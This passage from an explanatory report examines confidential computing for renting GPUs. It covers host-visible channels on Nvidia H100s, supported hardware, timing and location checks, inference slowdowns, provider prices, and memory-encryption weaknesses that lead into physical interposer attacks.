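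They identified six routes by which data travels between VM and GPU:

| Route | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Management requests and replies | Sees the order and number of messages; may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Small blocks of driver data | May infer the size of a transfer from its timing |
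| Fault reports | Notices of invalid memory access | Sees when a new report arrives |
| Unified virtual memory | Pages moving between main and GPU memory | Sees and can alter the queue and completion signals of the setup channel |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | Sees the orders and can alter the completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, training data and program code | Unknown |

On the first route, the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. To use this, a host first has to find the bookkeeping in main memory. This is easy because the table that lists the bookkeeping's location begins with the table's own address, so the host can check the start of each 4,096-byte page for a number that matches the page's address. Each test VM had 64 GB of memory, or about 16.8 million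 pages, which a computer can check quickly.

A host who has found the table can see which kinds of commands the driver sends. The host may also be able to make the card skip a command or run it twice by changing the pointers. Gu and colleagues consider this a partial loss of integrity, meaning the host might influence what the system does. They did not show that it reveals weights or prompts.

The timing result is weaker. They recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of a VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within the smaller range. A host could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones but learn little else from timing.

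Unified virtual memory moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically. On this route, the host could point the GPU's security processor to commands the host wrote, but the processor should reject them because it accepts only commands with a valid signature. The later steps are better protected because their queues are either encrypted or inside the GPU's closed memory.

Orders on the memory-wiping route are signed too, but the signal that reports completion is unprotected. A host who forged it might make the driver record the wipe as finished when it wasn't. The signal may be unprotected because the card's security processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The driver also creates an encryption key for this route but never uses it, and Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia plans to encrypt the orders later.

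CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, is the route that matters most to a renter because it carries the weights. The researchers could establish less about it than about the other routes because its main components are closed source. They saw CUDA request the right keys and call encryption functions, and from this they inferred how it probably protects weights, data and code. They found no leak there but marked its confidentiality and integrity as unknown, so a renter still has to rely on Nvidia's word that CUDA protects the weights.

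Nvidia also hasn't documented the 1,042 registers that still return values. Its engineers and its patents differ on which of the card's security processors switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia probably moved the task from one processor to the other as the design changed, and they point out that the choice doesn't affect security because both are inside the trusted part of the card. The conflicting accounts do show how hard the design is for outsiders to check.

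The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". This is reassuring for someone protecting a file of weights, which is bulk data, but less so for someone who wants to hide when a model is running or roughly what it is doing. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping as well. They tested one H100 at a time, so their results do not show whether Protected PCIe or the newer generations have the same weaknesses.

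### Confidential Bare Metal

In October 2026 Nvidia added a bare-metal option for confidential computing, which doesn't use a virtual machine. "Bare metal" means renting a whole physical server and installing one's own operating system directly on it. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻), dates the launch to October 21 and says the option is meant for developers of leading AI models who want to run them on other companies' servers.

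Nvidia now offers three forms of confidential computing. Confidential VMs work as described above. Confidential Containers give each pod its own hardware-protected environment on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. Confidential Bare Metal lets the model's owner operate and verify the whole environment, with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

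In a confidential VM, the host's hypervisor keeps running underneath the renter's software, so the processor has to defend against it continuously. Several of the attacks that Gu and colleagues cite used the hypervisor, for example to send the VM malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. On a bare-metal server, the renter's own operating system replaces the hypervisor, so the host has no software there from which to launch such an attack. The renter must also maintain and update the system.

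Confidentiality then depends on proving that the server started the renter's operating system and that nobody has changed it since. Jiemian's report mentions hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access controls. Nvidia's product page describes who controls the machine but not how these mechanisms work on bare metal, so it is hard to judge how well they would protect against a provider who can open the server's case.

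The first partners are established companies. According to Jiemian, Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in Model Vault, its service for running models in isolation, and Google Cloud is extending support to its Nvidia GB300 NVL72 machines. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support Nvidia's confidential computing more generally.

Confidential Bare Metal fits poorly with peer-to-peer marketplaces as they work today. The host would have to hand over the entire server, including the operating system that runs the marketplace's client software, which starts rentals and measures reliability. With a confidential VM, the host can keep that software and rent out the machine's other GPUs at the same time.

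## Why do consumer GPUs lack this protection, and what can a renter check instead?

Confidential computing depends on parts that gaming PCs lack or that Nvidia hasn't enabled on its gaming cards. On most peer-to-peer machines, the host can therefore read the weights no matter what software the renter installs. The renter can still test whether the machine has the advertised type of card and is near its listed location.

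### Which hardware qualifies

*Supported Platforms* lists the hardware for Confidential Containers, Nvidia's container version of confidential computing. The table combines that list with the *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0, which add the B300.

| Nvidia hardware | One GPU per confidential VM | Several GPUs per confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | Yes, in Protected PCIe mode |
| B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
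| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | Not listed |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation and Max-Q Editions | Not listed | Not listed |
| GeForce cards, such as the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 | Not listed | Not listed |
| DGX Spark | No | No |

The listed processors are AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, all server chips. The list includes no GeForce cards, though it isn't exhaustive, since Nvidia also advertises confidential computing for its Vera Rubin racks.

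Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in a Server Edition, a Workstation Edition and a Max-Q Edition for dense workstations, but only the Server Edition is on the list. Its datasheet (Nvidia, 2025) lists confidential computing as "Supported". If a marketplace offer mentions only "RTX PRO 6000", the renter can't tell which edition the host has.

A Blackwell GPU does not guarantee support for confidential computing, although Nvidia promotes it as a Blackwell feature. The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer built around the GB10, a chip that combines an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU. When a customer asked about confidential computing on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the answer was that the DGX Spark does not support it and that this limit is "specific to the GB10".

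AMD launched a competing data center product, the Instinct MI400 series, in July 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *AMD Launches AMD Instinct MI400 Series GPUs for Frontier AI, HPC* (2026). In its white paper on the architecture, AMD describes the MI455X as having a TEE, a hardware-based identity and optional encryption between GPUs. AMD's Radeon gaming cards appear to have no equivalent.

Intel provides TDX for processors and runs Trust Authority, a service that checks attestation reports. Intel (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 and B200 among the GPUs the service can check. That doesn't show whether Intel's own graphics cards have a confidential mode, so a renter should not assume they do.

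### What a gaming PC is missing

The business software company Red Hat (2026) lists four conditions for bringing a GPU inside a processor's protected area. The GPU must support confidential computing, the operator must start it in that mode, the link to the processor must be secure, and someone must attest the GPU before use. A typical gaming PC fails all four, and software can do little to fix this.

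Attestation needs a secret key inside the chip and startup code that records which firmware the card loads. Nvidia added security features to its GPUs gradually. According to Nvidia, the V100 could check that its firmware was authentic, and the next two generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper was the first generation with a root of trust on the chip and a startup process that outsiders can verify. Software can't replace the built-in key, because the host can copy any key that a program stores on the machine.

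The card also needs a mode that blocks the host from accessing its memory. The host's reads over PCIe bypass the renter's program, so only a barrier in the card can stop them.

A renter can't securely replace the missing encrypted link with a program that decrypts incoming data on the card, because the host could read the program's key from the card's unprotected memory.

In *Use non-CC GPU with CVM*, a discussion on Nvidia's forum, a developer tried attaching a GeForce RTX 3090 to an AMD confidential VM. After the GPU processed the data, the VM read back only ciphertext, probably because the card had written plain data to memory that the processor then tried to decrypt. With AMD's newer SEV-SNP, the attempt failed with an error. A respondent said the VM and GPU could exchange data through unencrypted shared memory, but this would expose the system to the hypervisor and to physical attacks.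 The developer could modify Nvidia's open-source driver to allow this, but attestation would fail.

An older card can run in a confidential VM, but its data isn't protected. According to a reply in *TDX Confidential VM with non-CC GPU*, TDX still protects data on the processor, while data on the GPU and the PCIe connection stays exposed. A marketplace could therefore truthfully advertise a "confidential VM" with such a card even though the host could take the weights from the GPU.

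Finally, ordinary gaming PCs lack a suitable processor. AMD builds SEV into its EPYC server chips, and Nvidia's list of supported processors includes no desktop models. Even if a GeForce card had every protection described above, an ordinary gaming PC would have no confidential VM for it to connect to.

### Attempts to do it in software

Outside researchers can't add the missing features, because Nvidia controls the cards' hardware and firmware. Gu and colleagues call this one of the greatest challenges in the field. They cite Graviton, a 2018 design that changed the GPU's command processor. Its inventors could test the design only in emulation.

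Nvidia experimented with this protection on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. A reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes the result, Ampere Protected Memory, as more of a proof of concept. It could keep data secret but could not protect the program or stop tampering. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia added several new features to the chip for the full version.

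*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that software can do more. It presents a software-only method for attesting an Nvidia A100, a data-center card without full confidential computing, and reports that the method keeps code and data secret even when malicious code is running on both the GPU and the CPU. Such methods typically give the device a calculation with a deadline too tight for altered code to meet.

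SAGE doesn't solve the problem for a gaming PC, however. According to Gu and colleagues, its verifier runs inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, so it still relies on protected hardware in the processor. Because the host owns the machine, it might also beat the deadline with faster hardware, a known weakness of timing-based attestation, or read the card's memory over PCIe after the check has passed. SAGE does show that a GPU without a built-in key can still support some form of attestation.

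### Technical limit or sales strategy?

Older gaming cards probably lack the necessary hardware, which Nvidia can't add with a driver update. The RTX 3090 belongs to the older Ampere generation. The RTX 4090 is newer, but according to the forum, "effectively just Hopper" supported attestation as late as November 2024.

The RTX 5090's lack of confidential computing is harder to explain. Nvidia says the card uses a chip called GB202. In *ERR_NVGPU*, a support page for its developer tools, Nvidia lists a server card, the RTX 6000D Blackwell Server Edition (BSE), under the same chip as two GeForce variants. If server and gaming cards share a chip design, the gaming version probably contains at least some of the circuits for confidential computing. This is an inference, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have publicly explained why the feature is missing.

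Having memory outside the GPU's package is unlikely to be the reason consumer GPUs lack this protection. Nvidia supports it on the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which uses GDDR7 chips outside the package, as the RTX 5090 does.

Nvidia limits other features to its more expensive cards too. In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, a customer whose cards couldn't exchange data directly was told that GeForce cards don't support this but professional and data-center cards do. This is consistent with market segmentation, in which a company withholds features from cheaper products so that businesses buy the more expensive ones.

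There are also practical reasons unrelated to price. Nvidia would have to give each gaming card a certified key, publish correct firmware measurements for card models from many manufacturers, and keep those measurements current for years. Few buyers would benefit, since most gaming PCs have unsuitable processors. The available evidence doesn't show whether one or both explanations are true.

### A supported GPU in the wrong machine

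Renting a listed GPU isn't enough either, because the machine's processor must also support confidential computing. In *Can I test Confidential Computing with H100 and TDX on Different Machines*, a customer had several servers with eight H100s each, but they couldn't run confidential jobs because their processors were too old for TDX. The customer also had a workstation that supported TDX, but no H100 to put in it. The GPU and the confidential VM need to be in the same machine because the VM takes control of the card directly.

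*Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* ties support to "a specific validated configuration". Nvidia's example is a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors, eight RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition cards and about 1.5 TB of memory. Changing the GPU generation, form factor, driver or firmware can put a machine outside the validated configuration.

On an AMD server, the host has to switch on SEV-SNP in the firmware and make it available to the kernel and hypervisor. The host also has to enable the IOMMU and put the GPU into confidential mode before the VM starts. Nvidia's sample configuration requires version 1.55 or later of AMD's SNP firmware. In the VM, Nvidia supports confidential computing only with its open-source kernel driver.

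The firmware and driver versions must also be compatible with one another. *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the card firmware, drivers and modes that suit each GPU. According to the matrix, version 1.6.0 of the firmware for Hopper servers may make a GPU disappear from the system during startup in Protected PCIe mode. After installing version 1.8.0 or later, the host can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

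Two further requirements don't suit how marketplaces usually rent out machines. Nvidia requires every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode, so a host can't offer some cards confidentially and the rest for ordinary rentals. Nvidia's documents differ on whether each card can go to a separate confidential VM. Nvidia also tells hosts not to install the GPU driver on the host system, but ordinary container rentals need it there. A host may therefore have to stop using the whole server for ordinary rentals in order to offer confidential ones.

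The renter doesn't have to inspect each of these settings, because attestation covers the ones that matter most for secrecy. If the host can't supply valid attestation reports, the renter should treat the machine as unprotected, whatever GPU it has.

### Identifying a card by its timing

On an ordinary machine, the renter normally learns the GPU's name from the driver, which the host can alter. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) proposes a way to check the card without the host's help or a key from Nvidia. The method relies on timing: a GPU's computing units sit at different distances from its memory, so they wait slightly different times for data.

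Their test is a normal GPU program that any renter can run:

1. It places one task on each computing unit and reads that unit's physical number.
2. It lets the units take turns, so that they don't slow each other down.
3. Each unit reads a chain of memory locations in which every read depends on the one before, and the program times the chain.
4. The program summarizes the times in a table of computing units and memory regions.
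5. It combines fingerprints of the summary, the program's code and its settings in a small certificate, which someone without a GPU can check later.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX PRO 6000 and an RTX 5090. They ran the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots. Each computing unit's delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, so the pattern of delays was very stable.

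Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000. Even after they removed differences in average speed, a simple classifier matched the timing profile of every computing unit to the correct card. But these are different products with 170 and 188 computing units, so a renter could tell them apart by counting. The experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish two RTX 5090s. For that, they rely on earlier research into GPU fingerprints.

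The evidence is better for recognizing a type of chip. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and the test divided its 148 computing units into two groups of 74. Reading memory on the same piece took 278 cycles, compared with 308 on the other. The H200 split into two groups of 66, while the older V100 showed no split. A host who rented out an H200 as a B200 would have to imitate the B200's structure as well as change the name. Alpay and Alpay didn't publish such a comparison for gaming cards.

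### Estimating where the machine is

The location test uses the speed of light. If a computer at a known place sends a message to the rented machine and gets a reply after time *ρ*, the machine can be no farther away than

*r* = ½ · *ρ* · *κ* · *c*

where *c* is the speed of light and *κ* is about two thirds, because light travels more slowly in optical fiber. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows about 100 km. Many such measurements produce overlapping circles, and the machine must be inside all of them.

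Alpay and Alpay checked the B200's location with RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one because its result was physically impossible for its registered location. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data center. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 km from it. The test rejected all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

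Accuracy depends on having a measuring device nearby. Measurements from 167 devices placed the V100 machine within 270 km of its stated site and again ruled out all 11 false locations. A cruder run on a machine in Sofia got replies from only 30 of 48 reference points, and its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. It ruled out nine wrong cities but not Reykjavik. The test can confirm a machine's region, and often its country, but can't identify the building or the owner.

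A host can delay replies to make the machine seem farther away, but can't make them arrive faster than light allows. A short delay is therefore good evidence that whatever replied is nearby, though it might not be the GPU. A host could put a small relay server in Sofia and forward the job to a GPU elsewhere.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the timing fingerprint closes this gap because the relay can't reproduce the GPU's pattern. This seems too optimistic, because the network test requires an answer within milliseconds but a full GPU snapshot takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough to fetch the genuine pattern from another country. A host with root access might also alter the test program or return an old recording, since no hardware key signs the result. Alpay and Alpay themselves limit the guarantee to "cooperative hosts".

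### Why the test can't detect snooping

The certificate can support a claim that the same card is still in use, that it is the advertised type, or that it is in the right region. A host that passes all these checks still has the same access to the card's memory as any other host.

Checking for unusual GPU timings wouldn't reliably reveal whether a host is copying a renter's model or data. The host can copy a model file from disk without using the GPU, which leaves the GPU's timings unchanged. Copying GPU memory over PCIe creates some traffic, but the RTX 5090's fingerprint hardly changed during six hours at full load. That stability helps identify a card but makes the fingerprint insensitive to copying. The host can also wait until the test is over to copy anything.

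Alpay and Alpay state that their method doesn't protect secrets while they are in use or verify firmware. They recommend confidential-computing attestation wherever the hardware offers it.

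## What does confidential GPU rental cost, and who offers it?

In published tests on a single H100, confidential mode typically reduced the tokens per second of small and mid-sized language models by 4% to 18%. Renting a confidential H100 costs from about $3 an hour, several times the price of the cheapest ordinary H100s. No marketplace appears to offer confidential mode on gaming PCs, but the Targon network lets outside owners of suitable servers join.

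### How much slower does a model run?

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed figures on how much confidential mode slows a GPU. Most of the team worked at Phala, which now rents out confidential GPUs. A model with eight billion weights, serving one request at a time, lost 6.9% of its speed on an H100 and 8.8% on an H200. A model with 70 billion weights lost almost nothing on the H100, but it produced only 2.5 tokens a second with or without confidential mode, so slow that nearly any added delay would be hard to notice.

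Researchers at ETH Zurich later got similar results. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Throughput fell by 4.4% to 7.5%, and it fell less with longer inputs and larger batches (groups of requests that the GPU handles together).

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on a Google Cloud machine. Confidential mode reduced Mistral-7B's throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, or 15%, with 10 requests arriving per second. It reduced Qwen3-30B's from 994 to 820, or 17.5%, at five requests per second. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential figure. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. Qwen3-30B reached its limit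 at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it.

Wang and colleagues didn't determine why their losses were two to four times those at ETH Zurich, but software may explain much of the difference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 with Intel TDX, using the same machine and disks with confidential mode on and off. A single B200 lost from less than 1% to 39% of its performance, depending on the model and serving software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they published the bad results along with the good ones.

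| Test | Hardware | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time | 6.9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
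| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 simultaneous requests, standard software | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, patched software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, patched software | About 3% |

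### Where the time goes

Almost all of the delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, not from the GPU's calculations.

A language model runs as a long series of small GPU programs, and the processor has to send a command to launch each one. Encrypting these commands raised the cost of a launch from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's tests. If generating one token for every request in the batch takes *n* launches, each launch costs an extra *δ*, and this step normally takes time *T*, then confidential mode lengthens the step by the fraction

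*n* · *δ* / *T*

With vLLM and a nine-billion-weight model, each step needed about 185 launches. An extra 12 microseconds per launch added 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, so the model ran about a third slower. A larger batch gives the GPU more to calculate in each step but needs about the same number of launches. If the step normally took 20 milliseconds, the same delay would lengthen it by only 11%.

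The processor also has to copy each new token back from the GPU. On an ordinary machine, the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the encrypted bounce buffer, and standard serving software waits for it to finish. This caused the 39% loss in the table, where the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%.

Large transfers are slower too, because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. In one test, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB/s into the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode. In another, they measured about 10 GB/s. At 3.5 GB/s, loading a 140 GB model takes 40 seconds instead of less than three. The delay hardly matters if the model then runs all day, but it would matter for a service that keeps swapping models.

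With several GPUs, the performance loss depends mostly on how much traffic passes between them. Encrypting NVLink reduced the B200s' bandwidth by about 10% when they combined results, and made small messages take four times as long. In the eight-GPU test, most of that traffic came from reading the prompt, so longer answers spread the overhead over more tokens. The loss fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

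### Settings that reduce the slowdown

The renter controls the software in a confidential VM, so most of the fixes don't need the host's cooperation:

- Turn on full CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU launches and submit them as one. In an artificial test with 181 launches per step, this cut the penalty from 141% extra time to 4%.
- Use serving software that copies tokens back in a separate thread. Asad and Grunseid report that this patch reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds on a single GPU, the same as in ordinary mode. Few standard releases include it yet.
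- Keep the weights and the data for ongoing conversations in GPU memory, since moving them to main memory and back means encrypting them each time.
- Don't split the model across more GPUs than it needs. Four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, with half the confidentiality penalty.

Tuning is harder than usual because confidential mode disables the GPU's profiling tools.

### What remains poorly measured

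None of these four studies measured fine-tuning an adapter on one GPU, which is a natural job for a marketplace renter. Only Asad and Grunseid tested training, using two in-house models on eight B200s. A training step took 11% to 13% longer in two setups and 24% longer in a third, which used FP8, an eight-bit number format. Their headline figure of 10% to 13% leaves out the FP8 result. Fine-tuning on one card may slow down less because a single GPU has no NVLink traffic to encrypt, but this is a guess.

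The studies also give no speeds for eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode. Confidential training across several machines looks slower than ordinary training, because Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or the startup of the confidential VM, which could matter for a job that lasts only minutes.

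### The extra cost per million tokens

If a machine costs *P* dollars an hour and produces *v* tokens per second, a million tokens cost

*P* · 1,000,000 / (3,600 · *v*)

The table applies this to the Mistral-7B speeds that Wang and colleagues measured. The confidential price is from Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace*, and the Runpod and Vast.ai prices are those given earlier for ordinary H100s.

| Machine | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
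|---|---|---|---|
| Phala, confidential | $3.08 | 1,239 | $0.69 |
| Same price, without the slowdown | $3.08 | 1,459 | $0.59 |
| Runpod Secure Cloud, ordinary | $2.89 | 1,459 | $0.55 |
| Vast.ai unverified, ordinary | about $0.90 | 1,459 | $0.17 |

The slowdown adds about 10 cents per million tokens, or 17.7%. If throughput falls by a fraction *s*, the cost per token rises by *s* / (1 − *s*), so a 15% loss of speed raises the cost by more than 15%.

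The choice of provider affects the cost more than the slowdown does. Moving from the cheapest Vast.ai machine to Phala would add about 42 cents even without the slowdown. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the Vast.ai and Runpod prices are for the PCIe version of the H100, which is slower than the version in the benchmark.

For a short job, Phala's 24-hour minimum matters more than both. Ten million tokens would take a little over two hours, but the renter would pay $73.92 for the whole day, or $7.39 per million tokens.

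A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 7B entirely on an Intel server processor inside a TEE. With small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the processor. The two cost the same at a batch size of 128, and the GPU's relative cost also improved with longer inputs.

### Large clouds and specialist providers

Microsoft and Google rent out confidential VMs on their own servers, and the renter controls the software inside. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* lists a single size, with one 94 GB H100. According to CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*, it costs $6.98 an hour in East US 2 and $7.89 in Central US. CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* lists the ordinary version at the same $6.98 in East US 2, so the confidential version there is slower but no more expensive.

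Google's H100 offer is harder to use for a long job. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get the machine only as a "spot" VM, which Google can take back at any time, or through "flex-start", which makes them wait for free capacity. They also have to switch on the GPU's confidential mode after creating the VM. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* rules out both reservations and clusters of several machines for the H100. Google's RTX PRO 6000 option is available on demand but still in preview, and it uses AMD SEV, not the newer SEV-SNP.

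Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an extra charge for each virtual processor and each gigabyte of memory. At the on-demand rates for ordinary AMD SEV machines, a VM the size of Wang and colleagues' would cost about 31 cents more an hour. The charge for Intel TDX may differ.

Phala specializes in confidential machines. Its customers run their own containers in an Intel TDX VM, so they can bring their own model. Besides the H100, it rents out the H200 for $5.50 an hour and the B300 for $8.50 an hour, with a 30-day minimum for the B300. Reserving an H100 lowers its price to $2.38 an hour. The H200's hourly price rose by 57% from $3.50 in May 2026 to $5.50 in late November. Phala calls the service a marketplace, but its page describes only how to rent GPUs, not how to offer them.

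Some confidential services accept only prompts. In Cohere's encrypted Model Vault, customers send requests to models that Cohere supports, and the hardware is meant to hide those requests from both Cohere and the cloud provider. This suits a company with private documents but not someone with private weights to run. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), a Cohere director says encryption costs nothing extra, but according to Cohere's FAQ, the encrypted version is priced separately.

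### Networks that outside hosts can join

The idea of protecting jobs on strangers' machines with hardware predates confidential GPUs. Dang, Le Tien and Chang (2018), in *Fair Marketplace for Secure Outsourced Computations*, designed Kosto, a marketplace of independent machines with Intel SGX, the older kind of processor TEE. A rental works as follows:

1. A broker matches a client with a host.
2. The client locks the payment in an escrow on the Ethereum blockchain and sends the host a program with encrypted input.
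3. The host starts the program inside an SGX enclave, as Intel calls its protected areas. The client releases the input's key only after attestation.
4. Code inside the enclave measures the work, so neither side can falsify the bill.
5. The client receives an encrypted result and can decrypt it only in a way that guarantees the host's payment.

In the prototype, the enclave added as little as 3% to the running time of jobs that were mostly calculation, while jobs that moved a lot of data took 1.5 times as long. Kosto did not protect GPUs.

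Targon, a network run by Manifold Labs, now applies a similar idea to data-center GPUs. It is part of Bittensor, a blockchain project that pays participants in its own token. Renters get a full VM with up to eight GPUs and log in by SSH. Targon treats the machine's owner as a possible attacker and releases the disk key only after checking the VM's Intel TDX measurements. It also offers bare-metal servers, which it says are not confidential.

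Outside hosts can join by installing Targon's own operating system, which won't install if TDX is off. The steps in Targon's *SN4 Mining Setup* include providing a Bittensor key and the machine's IP address but don't mention an identity check. TAO Daily's *How Targon Supply Portal Could Reshape How Compute Gets Monetized* describes an alternative for data centers, where Manifold handles the blockchain side and pays them weekly in ordinary money.

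An example in the setup guide sets a target payment to hosts of $2.90 an hour for each H200, with a cap of $3.50 and a minimum of eight cards. At the target rate, a host with eight would earn about $203,000 a year. The network funds these payments by issuing new tokens, so they don't show what renters pay. Targon posts live rental prices on its website.

Lium also has a setup guide for hosts who want to offer confidential VMs.

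| Provider | What the renter controls | Can outside hosts join? | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A whole VM | No | H100: $6.98 to $7.89 |
| Google Cloud | A whole VM | No | GPU machine price plus a surcharge |
| Phala | Containers in a confidential VM | Not advertised | H100: $3.08; H200: $5.50; B300: $8.50 |
| Targon | A whole VM | Yes, with suitable servers | Live prices |
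| Cohere | Prompts only | No | Sources conflict on any surcharge |

### Can individuals offer confidential machines?

An individual could apparently join Targon today, but only with server hardware that few people own. Manifold Labs has considered admitting ordinary PCs, and its *Announcing TargonOS* (2026) described a cheaper "community tier" for cards such as the RTX 4090. This tier would replace TDX with a TPM, a small security chip in most modern PCs that records which software the machine started. The host would be unable to log in to the locked-down operating system, and the disk would stay encrypted.

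The renter's data would still be in memory without TDX encryption. Manifold Labs acknowledges that "a highly sophisticated attacker with physical access" might extract it, and the host of a home PC always has physical access. This tier would prevent casual snooping better than an ordinary container does, but it isn't confidential computing in the sense used here. It doesn't seem to have opened under the current system, since Targon's installation guide requires TDX.

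Manifold also plans to sell confidential machines for the home. Targon's *Confidential Computing Hardware* advertises the Tower Pro, which has an "earning mode" that rents out idle GPUs over the network. So far, buyers can only join a waiting list. Prices range from $57,500 with an RTX 5090, which is not on Nvidia's list of supported cards, to $305,900 with an H200.

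## Does the protection hold when the host owns the machine?

The protection does not hold against a skilled host. In 2025 and 2026, researchers forged attestation reports for Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs, twice with parts costing less than $200. The attacks target the processor and its memory, not the GPU. This is enough to expose the weights, because the VM holds them before passing them to the GPU.

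### Why encrypted memory still gives things away

Server processors encrypt memory in small blocks. For a VM's key *K*, an address *a* and a plaintext *P*, the memory module receives

*C* = Encrypt(*K*, *a*, *P*)

Nothing else goes into the calculation, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. Suppose a program in the VM writes four answers to one address, one after another, and someone records what reaches the memory module. With made-up ciphertexts, the recording might look like this:

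| Write | What the program writes | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9F3A |
| 2 | no | 41C7 |
| 3 | no | 41C7 |
| 4 | yes | 9F3A |

The observer has no key but can see that the second and third answers are the same. An observer who also knows that the program started with "yes" can work out all four answers.

This works only for values with few possibilities. A 16-byte block of a model holds eight two-byte weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. Secret keys are easier targets because signing programs often process them in small pieces that each have only a few possible values.

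The other weakness is that the processor can't tell whether a block is the latest version. Suppose a VM allows three password attempts and keeps count of the remaining attempts in memory. After a wrong guess, it writes "2" over "3". If that write never reaches the memory module, the VM later reads "3", which decrypts correctly, and the attacker can go on guessing. The encrypted link to the GPU has the missing guarantee, called freshness, because both ends count their messages, but server memory has no such count.

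Intel gave up this guarantee to protect more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that SGX on PC processors had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server version supports 1 TB. To keep the guarantee at that size, the processor would have to track the current version of each of about 17 billion 64-byte blocks.

Software on the host can't normally exploit the lack of freshness protection. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists replaying old ciphertext among four ways a hypervisor could manipulate VMs under AMD's earlier designs. SEV-SNP blocks all four with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each page of memory. The processor checks this table before allowing access. An interposer sits between the processor and the memory module, where the RMP check doesn't apply.

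### WireTap and Battering RAM

In 2025, two teams published attacks on servers with DDR4, the older of the two kinds of memory now in use. Both attacks require someone to open the server and insert a device called an interposer.

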